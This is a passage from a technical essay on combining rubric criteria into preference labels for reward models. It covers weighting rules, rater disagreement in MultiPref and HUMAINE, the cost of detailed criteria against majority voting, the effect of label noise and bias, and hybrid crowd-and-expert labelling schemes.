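A majority rule counts the criteria on which each answer is better, so every criterion has equal weight. Here the result is a tie, but if the rubric's author had split helpfulness into "covers the bedding" and "covers the carpets", A would win two to one.

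Under strict dominance, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule needs no weights, but it leaves the flea pair undecided.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use a more flexible rule. Someone first states which weightings are acceptable, and an answer wins only if every one of them favors it:

$$\text{A wins if } S(w) > 0 \text{ for every } w \in W, \qquad \text{B wins if } S(w) < 0 \text{ for every } w \in W$$

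Here $W$ is the set of permitted weightings. If a veterinarian requires truthfulness to outweigh helpfulness by at least 0.1, B wins the flea pair whatever the exact weights. If $W$ includes all positive weightings, the rule gives the same results as dominance. Narrowing $W$ can settle more pairs but never reverses one already settled.

Adding criteria makes conflicts between them more likely. With three criteria, one answer dominates the other in 14 of the 27 possible patterns of wins and ties. With five, this falls to 62 of 243, and with ten, to about 3%. Real answers conflict less often than this, because an answer that is better in one way is often better in others, but a long checklist will still often need weights.

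Weighting all criteria equally by default is risky. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an answer can earn credit three times for the same recommendation.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the criteria in pairs and pick the more important one in each, which then got a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The final preference can depend on the size of that multiple as well as on which criteria matter more. Suppose the only criteria for the Paris question are correctness, a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness counts twice as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie. If it counts three times as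 much, the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

On six benchmarks, this method agreed with the preference labels 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The two approaches differed only in their weights. The gain may not carry over to human raters, because a model checked the criteria and the researchers chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark.

Averages over many tasks can be less sensitive to the choice of weights. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four other ways of weighting automatic checks against rubric scores. The average scores of three AI agents moved by less than 1.5 points, and their order stayed the same. An agent that averages higher on every component stays ahead under any weights, but when criteria conflict within a single pair, the label depends on the weights.

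### Raters who agree with themselves but not with each other

Pan and colleagues also tested how well dominance predicts people's overall choices. They used MultiPref, whose raters had judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as the overall winner. They applied dominance to each rater's own answers on the criteria and checked whether the result contradicted that rater's overall choice. They then repeated the test using other raters' answers on the criteria to predict the same overall choice.

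| Whose answers on the criteria | Cases | Contradicted the rater's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 2,707 | 16 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three raters | 2,707 | 780 (28.8%) |
| The rater's own | 2,175 | 12 (0.6%) |
| One other rater | 2,175 | 651 (29.9%) |

The first two rows cover the same cases, and so do the last two. In every case, the rater chose an overall winner, and each set of answers in the comparison also gave a winner by dominance.

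The rule and the target stayed the same, so the difference must come from how people answered the criteria. Averaging isn't the cause, because a single other rater's answers produced a similar gap. A few unusual raters didn't create the gap either, since 73 of the 80 raters in the test had fewer contradictions when the rule used their own answers, and none had more.

Splitting the question into three therefore did not by itself make raters agree. Raters were consistent with themselves, but they disagreed with each other about which answer was more helpful or truthful. Because a rater's answers on the criteria nearly always match their overall choice, the 29.9% is probably close to how often two raters chose opposite answers.

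Raters' self-consistency is less impressive than the 0.6% figure makes it look, because they seldom reported a conflict between criteria. When they chose an overall winner, dominance also picked a winner from their answers on the individual criteria 93% of the time (3,269 of 3,515 cases). Perhaps few pairs involved a trade-off, but the same pattern would appear if there were a halo effect, with raters' overall impressions influencing their answers on each criterion.

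The test doesn't compare crowd raters with experts. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject rated each MultiPref pair. A crowdworker's "other raters" were therefore two experts and another crowdworker, and Pan and colleagues did not report separate results for experts and crowdworkers. Someone could repeat the test, replacing crowdworkers' answers only with experts' answers, and check whether the two groups differ mainly on truthfulness.

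Even that would not show whether the criteria had helped, because every MultiPref rater answered them. Without a comparison group that gave only an overall preference, the 28.8% could be better or worse than it would have been without the criteria.

### Pairs that need weights

HUMAINE, a much larger dataset, gives a better idea of how often weights are necessary. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain were recruited through Prolific, which employs all three researchers. Participants chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or called a tie, on four criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. They also picked an overall winner.

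Pan and colleagues applied their rules to 30,425 of these comparisons. Dominance gave a winner in 78.0% of them. To settle more, they allowed each of the four criteria any weight from 0.20 to 0.40. If three criteria favor A and one favors B, A always wins, because the three weigh at least 0.60 together and the one weighs at most 0.40. If two favor A, one favors B and one is a tie, the pair stays undecided, because the criterion for B may weigh as much as the two for A together. With equal weights, A would win that pair.

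The table shows how often each step contradicted the participant's own overall choice. The last row is calculated from the counts that Pan and colleagues report.

| Pattern of answers | Comparisons | With an overall winner | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, no criterion against | 23,732 | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | 756 | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 2,002 | 13.1% |

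The added weights settled only another 2.5% of all comparisons, with an error rate more than four times that of dominance. Counting criteria is least accurate when the count is close, which is also when a developer most needs a rule. Having a person review the two-against-one cases, about 8% of the decisions, would have caught 263 of the 487 contradictions that equal weights produced.

Participants may also have weighed some criteria more than others. When trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion against the other three, 6.2% of participants sided with it, compared with 2.8% when the lone criterion was one of the others. Each figure is based on only 14 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

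Dominance settled so many pairs partly because participants often called ties, and a tie on one criterion never stops an answer from winning. On trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Many conversations may have raised no safety question, but a tie can also mean that the rater couldn't tell, and dominance treats both cases alike. Suppose a crowd rater finds A more helpful but marks the answers as equally truthful because they don't know the safe dose of a drug. A then wins by dominance. A veterinarian who knows that A has the dose wrong sees a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness and may well choose B. A separate "can't tell" option would let the developer send such pairs to an expert.

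HUMAINE involved no subject experts, and the same person supplied both the answers on the criteria and the overall choice. Its low error rates therefore measure how well a rule reproduces one person's judgment, not how close that person comes to an expert.

### The same answers but different choices

A crowd rater could match an expert's ratings on every criterion and still prefer the other answer. In the flea example, both might agree that A is more helpful and B more truthful. But the crowd rater may choose A because they want a complete plan, while the veterinarian chooses B to avoid spreading a false claim. More training on what "truthful" means would not make their choices match, because they already agree that B is more truthful.

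Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four raters agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, but the criteria favored different answers. In seven of these pairs, raters chose opposite winners overall. In four of the seven, the raters who disagreed had also given identical answers about how strong each advantage was. Raters never chose opposite winners in the 50 pairs where they agreed about the criteria and the criteria did not conflict. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not check whether the disagreements were between crowdworkers and experts.

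Some of these disagreements may come from the rating form. A rater could mark "B is more truthful" because A makes a small mistake about winter or because A recommends a fatal overdose, and even a five-point scale has only one mark for "much better". An expert may recognize that one error outweighs everything else, but fixed weights can't reflect that unless the rubric makes an exception for fatal errors.

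If researchers apply the same weights to everyone's answers, two people who agree on every criterion will always get the same overall preference. This can make crowd raters appear closer to experts than they are. For example, if the weights favor friendly closings over correct facts, crowd raters and experts who agree on every criterion will get the same bad label, and their measured agreement will be perfect. A fair test compares the combined crowd label with an overall choice made by independent experts without the weights.

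### Who should set the weights

When nobody sets the weights, each rater sets their own privately. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined how much discretion this leaves them. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers, if either, each of 21 chatbot principles favored. The pairs came from the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues and from a dataset by the *Safe RLHF* team. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, either at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, or no principle favored either answer.

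Even when there was a consensus, human labels contradicted it in 28.9% of cases in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreadings of the principles or failures to apply them. Both descriptions are harsh on the raters because they had never received this list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers.

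AI judges make unstated trade-offs too. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, pairs of answers to simple tasks and five criteria, without saying how to prioritize them. In 400 presentations of pairs where the criteria conflicted, the model picked a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those it gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another. Whenever it picked a winner and one answer was better on more criteria, it picked that answer. A developer who asks a model to combine crowd raters' answers may therefore get a majority rule across criteria without having chosen one. When the instructions told the model to leave conflicts undecided, it always did.

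One option is to infer the weights from raters' own choices. If a rater picks B in the flea pair, truthfulness must weigh more than helpfulness for that rater. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier conflicts from each of the 80 MultiPref raters to narrow the range of possible weights. For two raters, no weights fit all their choices. For the others, the method settled another 110 cases, but in the 106 where the rater had chosen an overall winner, the result differed from the rater's choice 15.1% of the time. Four conflicts are little evidence for inferring weights, and people may weigh truthfulness differently for a joke than for a drug dose.

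Weights inferred from crowd raters' choices would also bring the labels closer to the crowd's judgment, not the experts', because they would preserve whatever the crowd overlooks or undervalues. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered overall quality scores, factual errors and inconsistency counted for much less than some other errors. Crowd workers may care less about facts than experts do, or they may miss so many of these errors that the effect on their scores looks small.

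Experts could set the weights instead, at least for questions that require their knowledge. Yang and colleagues recommend exploring this for fields such as healthcare, where a model may not know which criteria matter most. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking the weights by comparing their order with an expert panel's ranking of the criteria. It also proposes calculating how much of its score an answer keeps after failing one criterion that the panel considers essential. If 20 criteria had equal weight, for example, an answer that recommended a dangerous dose could fail only one of them and still score 95%.

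Subject experts aren't always the right people to decide trade-offs between criteria. A veterinarian can judge how serious a wrong dose is, but has no special authority on how much brevity matters. Coyne advises choosing raters separately for each dimension, and that advice could extend to choosing who sets each dimension's weight.

Developers can also postpone the decision by storing the answers on each criterion separately. *Safe RLHF* set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training, after crowdworkers had finished labelling. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used the *BeaverTails* labels similarly, testing five weights between 0.2 and 0.8. The same labels can then be used to train both a cautious medical chatbot and a more forthcoming research tool.

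Some disagreements about priorities may not need a single answer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models whose combined votes match the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A. This suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. If 60% of crowd raters miss a wrong dose and prefer the response that contains it, reward models that accurately match their split will give that response 60% of the vote.

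### One criterion per rater

If researchers combine the answers by rule, no rater has to answer every question. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose labelling each pair on a single criterion and using different criteria for different parts of the dataset, such as helpfulness for one pair and truthfulness for another. Each pair still needs only one judgment, but the question is simpler and the rater doesn't have to weigh criteria against each other.

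Pooling labels from different criteria causes problems because the better answer on one criterion may be worse overall. In UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, the criteria conflict in nearly 30% of samples. Researchers therefore trained a small reward model for each criterion. For each labeled pair, they used the models for the other criteria to predict which answer those criteria would favor, and they kept the pairs where the predictions most strongly supported the label. Models trained on 30% of the UltraFeedback data, selected this way, did better than models trained on all the pooled labels.

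This evidence is indirect because the team simulated the scheme by hiding most of the ratings in existing datasets, rather than hiring raters to judge one criterion each. The method also treats conflicts mainly as poor data and tends to discard them. That is reasonable if the conflicts are mistakes, but when accuracy and helpfulness really favor different answers, it removes the pairs that could show a model which criterion should take priority.

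A different version would give every pair to several raters, each judging one criterion. A crowd rater could judge whether an answer is easy to follow while a veterinarian checks the dose. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, assigned criteria to panels similarly. Crowd raters helped check for severe faults such as endless repetition or text in the wrong language, while expert panels handled the tasks in their own fields.

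Nobody in such a scheme necessarily judges the answer as a whole, so the weights matter even more. A developer could have independent experts choose an overall winner for a sample of pairs and see how often the combined label matches. If the mismatches are mostly on pairs where the criteria favor different answers, the weights are probably the problem. If there are also mismatches on pairs where the criteria agree, the raters are probably misapplying the criteria, or the list is missing something the experts noticed.

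## What detailed criteria cost and what they do for the reward model

Detailed criteria slow raters down. A developer could spend the same money on more raters who each make a quick choice, so criteria are worth the extra time only if they improve the labels more than extra raters would.

### One careful label or several quick ones

Suppose a crowd rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and different raters' errors are independent. The majority of three raters is right when all three are right or only one is wrong:

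$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

In *JudgmentBench*, scoring two answers with a rubric took lawyers about as long as five direct choices. If a rubric slows crowd raters down as much, it has to raise one rater's accuracy from 70% to about 84% to match a majority vote of five raters choosing directly, assuming their errors are independent. If a rubric takes only three times as long as a direct choice, 78% is enough.

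A developer can reduce the cost of quick choices further by stopping once three raters agree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of five but needs only 3.9 choices on average.

The break-even point also depends on how good the raters are to begin with.

| One quick choice | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% right | 35% | 32% |
| 55% right | 57% | 59% |
| 70% right | 78% | 84% |
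| 80% right | 90% | 94% |

Majority voting helps little when raters are close to guessing. If each rater is right 55% of the time, a rubric that costs as much as five choices only has to raise one rater's accuracy by four points to match a vote of five. If accuracy is 40%, which can happen if most raters fall for the same confidently stated mistake, extra votes make the label worse.

These figures leave out the cost of writing the criteria. General rules like Sparrow's apply to thousands of pairs, so they add little to the cost of each. Criteria for a single prompt are harder to justify. If a veterinarian needs 30 minutes to write them and 5 minutes to compare two answers, writing them saves the veterinarian time only if crowd raters judge more than six pairs of answers to that prompt. The InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine answers per prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs, but many datasets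 have only one or two pairs per prompt.

### Errors that voting cannot remove

The calculation changes if raters share errors. Suppose there are 100 pairs about pets. On 80 of them, each crowd rater is right 80% of the time. The other 20 contain a confidently stated wrong dose, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. A single rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right on only 79% of pairs, because the majority does worse than a single rater on the 20 with the wrong dose. Adding more raters never raises the majority's accuracy to 81%.

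A criterion that gives the safe dose might raise accuracy on those 20 pairs from 30% to 80%. One rater using it would be right on 80% of all pairs, within a percentage point of the highest accuracy that any number of quick choices can reach. A criterion that only requires the answer to be accurate might take just as long to apply and not improve the rater's accuracy.

How often crowd raters share errors probably depends on the task. In OpenAI's summary project, one labeler matched researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three matched them 77%. If the labelers' errors were independent, the majority would have matched about 78% of the time, after allowing for the researchers' own disagreements, so voting worked nearly as well as it could. But those labelers could check each summary against a short post. More votes would probably not have helped the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues'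 study, who missed most of the factual errors in answers with an authoritative tone.

### What wrong labels do in training

A reward model learns from many pairs, so it can recover from some wrong labels. Suppose people prefer answer A with probability $p$, and a share $e$ of the labels are reversed at random. The share of labels favoring A becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

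Labeling errors at rate $e$ leave the direction of the average preference unchanged but multiply its strength by $1-2e$. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. That is about 6.3 times as many labels when 30% are wrong and 3.2 times as many when 22% are.

This makes it harder for criteria to break even, because the developer can spend extra choices on new pairs instead of votes. With raters who are right 70% of the time, about 6.3 single choices do the work of one perfect label. Majorities of three need fewer pairs but three choices for each, so the total is more than nine. If a careful label costs as much as five quick choices and is right with probability $q$, it breaks even when

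$$\frac{5}{(2q-1)^2} = 6.25, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \approx 0.95$$

For training, then, criteria would have to raise accuracy from 70% to 95%, rather than to 84%. This assumes that errors are random and that new pairs are cheap, which they usually are when models write the answers. For a test set, each label has to be right, so the 84% from the comparison with voting applies.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate by swapping labels in the preference data that Bai and colleagues released. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were swapped,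 which made the damage easier to see.

A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that does this. If $L$ is the loss for the label as given and $L_{\text{rev}}$ is the loss for the reversed label, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2e}$$

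Dividing by $1-2e$ restores the strength of the preference but also amplifies the noise, so the correction doesn't replace the missing data. The correction assumes the same error rate for every pair, but according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Estimated error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%.

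Errors that lean one way are a different problem, because the reward model learns them. Suppose raters favor longer answers, so that each extra word adds $b$ to the log odds of choosing an answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the score the answer deserves and $\ell(y)$ is its length, the model that best fits the labels is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,\ell(y)$$

More data only make the estimate of $b$ more precise, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about biases that raters share because they work under the same conditions. Length can affect the scores even when the labels have no consistent bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on pure noise ordered answers by length.

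Detailed criteria can be worth their cost when they remove a bias that raters share, even if they hardly change overall accuracy. They can also add such a bias. For example, a rubric that gives a point for every topic an answer mentions favors long answers.

### Does finer feedback train better reward models?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few recent tests with human labels. The same annotators worked under three conditions, each with a different set of preference pairs. In the first, they saw only the conversation and two answers. In the second, they also got notes that a language model had written for each pair, covering the task type, the qualities a good answer should have and guidelines for choosing. In the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to look up facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. The researchers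 then trained a reward model on each set of labels combined with the same starting data.

| Annotators' information | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With written criteria and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Criteria added 0.7 points, and the protocol with its tools added another 2.1. Before the annotators started, models trained on the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from criteria alone could come from the choice of pairs. The gain from tools is too large for that, and it suggests that annotators needed evidence more than a description of a good answer. These are benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the annotators' labels moved closer to experts'.

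Older studies, which used much weaker language models, had mixed results. In the best known, Wu and colleagues (2023) had the same crowd workers do two tasks. In one, they marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in a single answer. In the other, they compared four answers to the same question, which makes six pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, so the researchers concluded that detailed feedback costs no more than comparisons. That is true per question, but the comparisons produced six preference labels, while the detailed feedback covered only one answer.

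A reward model trained on the workers' judgments of completeness predicted such judgments correctly 70.9% of the time, while one trained on their overall preferences predicted those correctly 57.2% of the time. Completeness was therefore easier to predict. But each model was tested on the same kind of crowd labels it was trained on, so these results don't show that the first model was closer to an expert.

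The team then tuned one language model with three detailed reward models and another with the overall preferences. Workers preferred the first model's answer in 61 of 200 cases (30.5%) and the second's in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be chance. The first model's lead on completeness, 39 to 19, is less likely to be. But the detailed reward models also scored separate parts of an answer instead of giving one score at the end, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

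The same experiment illustrates the risk of leaving out a criterion. When the researchers removed the reward model for relevance, answers became about 76% longer, because the language model copied large parts of the source passages.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with choices on the same answers. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The researchers trained reward models on different parts of these data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

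| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Training on five ratings did no better than training on one. The other four questions may still have helped, because the annotators had answered all of them before choosing and may have chosen more carefully as a result. Differences of less than a point are also hard to separate from chance on a benchmark of this size. The best result came from using both ratings and choices, perhaps because choices capture differences that ratings miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

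The study also shows why it is important to check how researchers cleaned their labels. Cleaning raised the annotators' quadratic weighted kappa on the choices from 0.489 to 0.878 without improving their judgment. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs with wide or nearly balanced disagreement.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that detailed feedback does not always improve a reward model. The researchers used about 5,000 computer-generated images, each with satisfaction scores from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average score directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's scores for new images more accurately. When people compared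 images favored by the two kinds of model, they preferred each kind's images about a quarter of the time and were unsure about the rest.

However, people supplied only the satisfaction scores and an AI system supplied the attributes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when crowd raters judge each attribute. The study is more informative about choosing the right criteria. In a second experiment, the researchers invented a rule that labeled images good or bad based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained only on the good-or-bad label. Adding other attributes helped little, and a model trained only on the wrong attributes did much worse.

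The researchers also timed people comparing images. An overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, while the eight comparisons on image quality took 186 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long. People were unsure about "funny" 98.6% of the time, so paying for ratings on that criterion would have wasted money.

Many newer projects have models both write and apply the criteria. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones, and another checked each answer against them. Refining the criteria this way raised a small language model's win rate against a stronger one from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. The model that wrote the criteria also judged the wins. The experiment also can't show whether crowd raters would apply the criteria correctly.

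### How much better, not just which one

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer takes less time than a rubric and may give the reward model more to learn from. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, weighting each choice by its strength raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7. A "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, but researchers have to choose those weights.

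In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the reward model learn where one level of preference ends and the next begins. For example, it might learn that a score difference between 0.5 and 1.5 usually means "slightly better". They trained on human labels from HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. In one comparison on RewardBench, a model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a model trained the ordinary way on binary choices.

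Its advantage over older ways of using preference strength was less consistent. Across three language models and two datasets, the main version had the best RewardBench average in only three of six cases. The researchers also report that its errors were 87% smaller, measured by how far the wrong answer's score exceeded the right one's. That figure is hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed scale, so halving every score would halve the size of the errors without correcting any of them.

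However, results hardly changed when the researchers shifted the labels by one level, because the learned boundaries shifted too. Raters who disagree about what counts as "much better" may therefore do little harm, as long as they pick the better response.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose defining rating levels numerically for raters, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people would prefer that answer. In their tests, five-level labels raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0%, but the labels were simulated from another reward model's scores. Real raters may be bad at guessing what share of people would agree with them.

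Quick choices from several raters can also indicate how strong a preference is without asking anyone to rate it, since a 5–0 vote suggests a stronger preference than a 3–2 vote. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among MultiPref's raters to measure preference strength, their reward model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, with about 30% fewer pairs. The saving is in pairs rather than labels, because measuring agreement takes several labels per pair.

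### Quick choices for most pairs and experts for the rest

A developer can use different labeling methods for different pairs. Suppose that, for the same 100 pairs about pets, a veterinarian is right on 90% of pairs of either kind and each of their labels costs as much as ten quick choices. A careful crowd label costs as much as five quick choices.

| Scheme | Cost per pair, in quick choices | Labels that are right |
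|---|---|---|
| Five quick choices | 5 | 79% |
| One crowd rater with criteria that state the safe dose | 5 | 80% |
| Two quick choices, and the veterinarian if they differ | 5.4 | 84% |
| The veterinarian for the 20 dose pairs, three quick choices for the rest | 4.4 | 90% |
| The veterinarian for every pair | 10 | 90% |

Sending disputed pairs to an expert beats five votes here at nearly the same cost. But the veterinarian never sees the 13 pairs where the two crowd raters agree on the wrong answer, about ten of which contain the wrong dose. Choosing the expert's pairs by subject works better because it doesn't rely on the crowd noticing a problem.

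It does require someone to recognize the risky pairs, and a checklist item could help. A crowd rater may not know whether a dose is safe, but can answer "Does either answer give a dose?" Raters would still miss some risky pairs, so 90% is the best case.

The savings grow with experts' pay. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers $16.50 an hour, while recruiters in 2026 were offering attorneys $400 an hour, about 24 times as much. At that ratio, choosing pairs by subject would cost as much per pair as about 7 quick choices, instead of 24.

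No published study seems to have measured such a scheme with crowd raters and subject experts. The nearest results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which combined human labels with labels from language models. When the reward model misjudged a human-labelled pair, the system found up to eight similar pairs and had language models label them, using human-labelled pairs as examples. In a separate test, labels from language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

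A developer could use the same method to send an expert the pairs that resemble the reward model's known mistakes. It would also make sense to send the expert a random sample of pairs on which crowd raters agreed. In the pet example, about a fifth of those labels are wrong, so checking a few dozen would probably reveal the problem.
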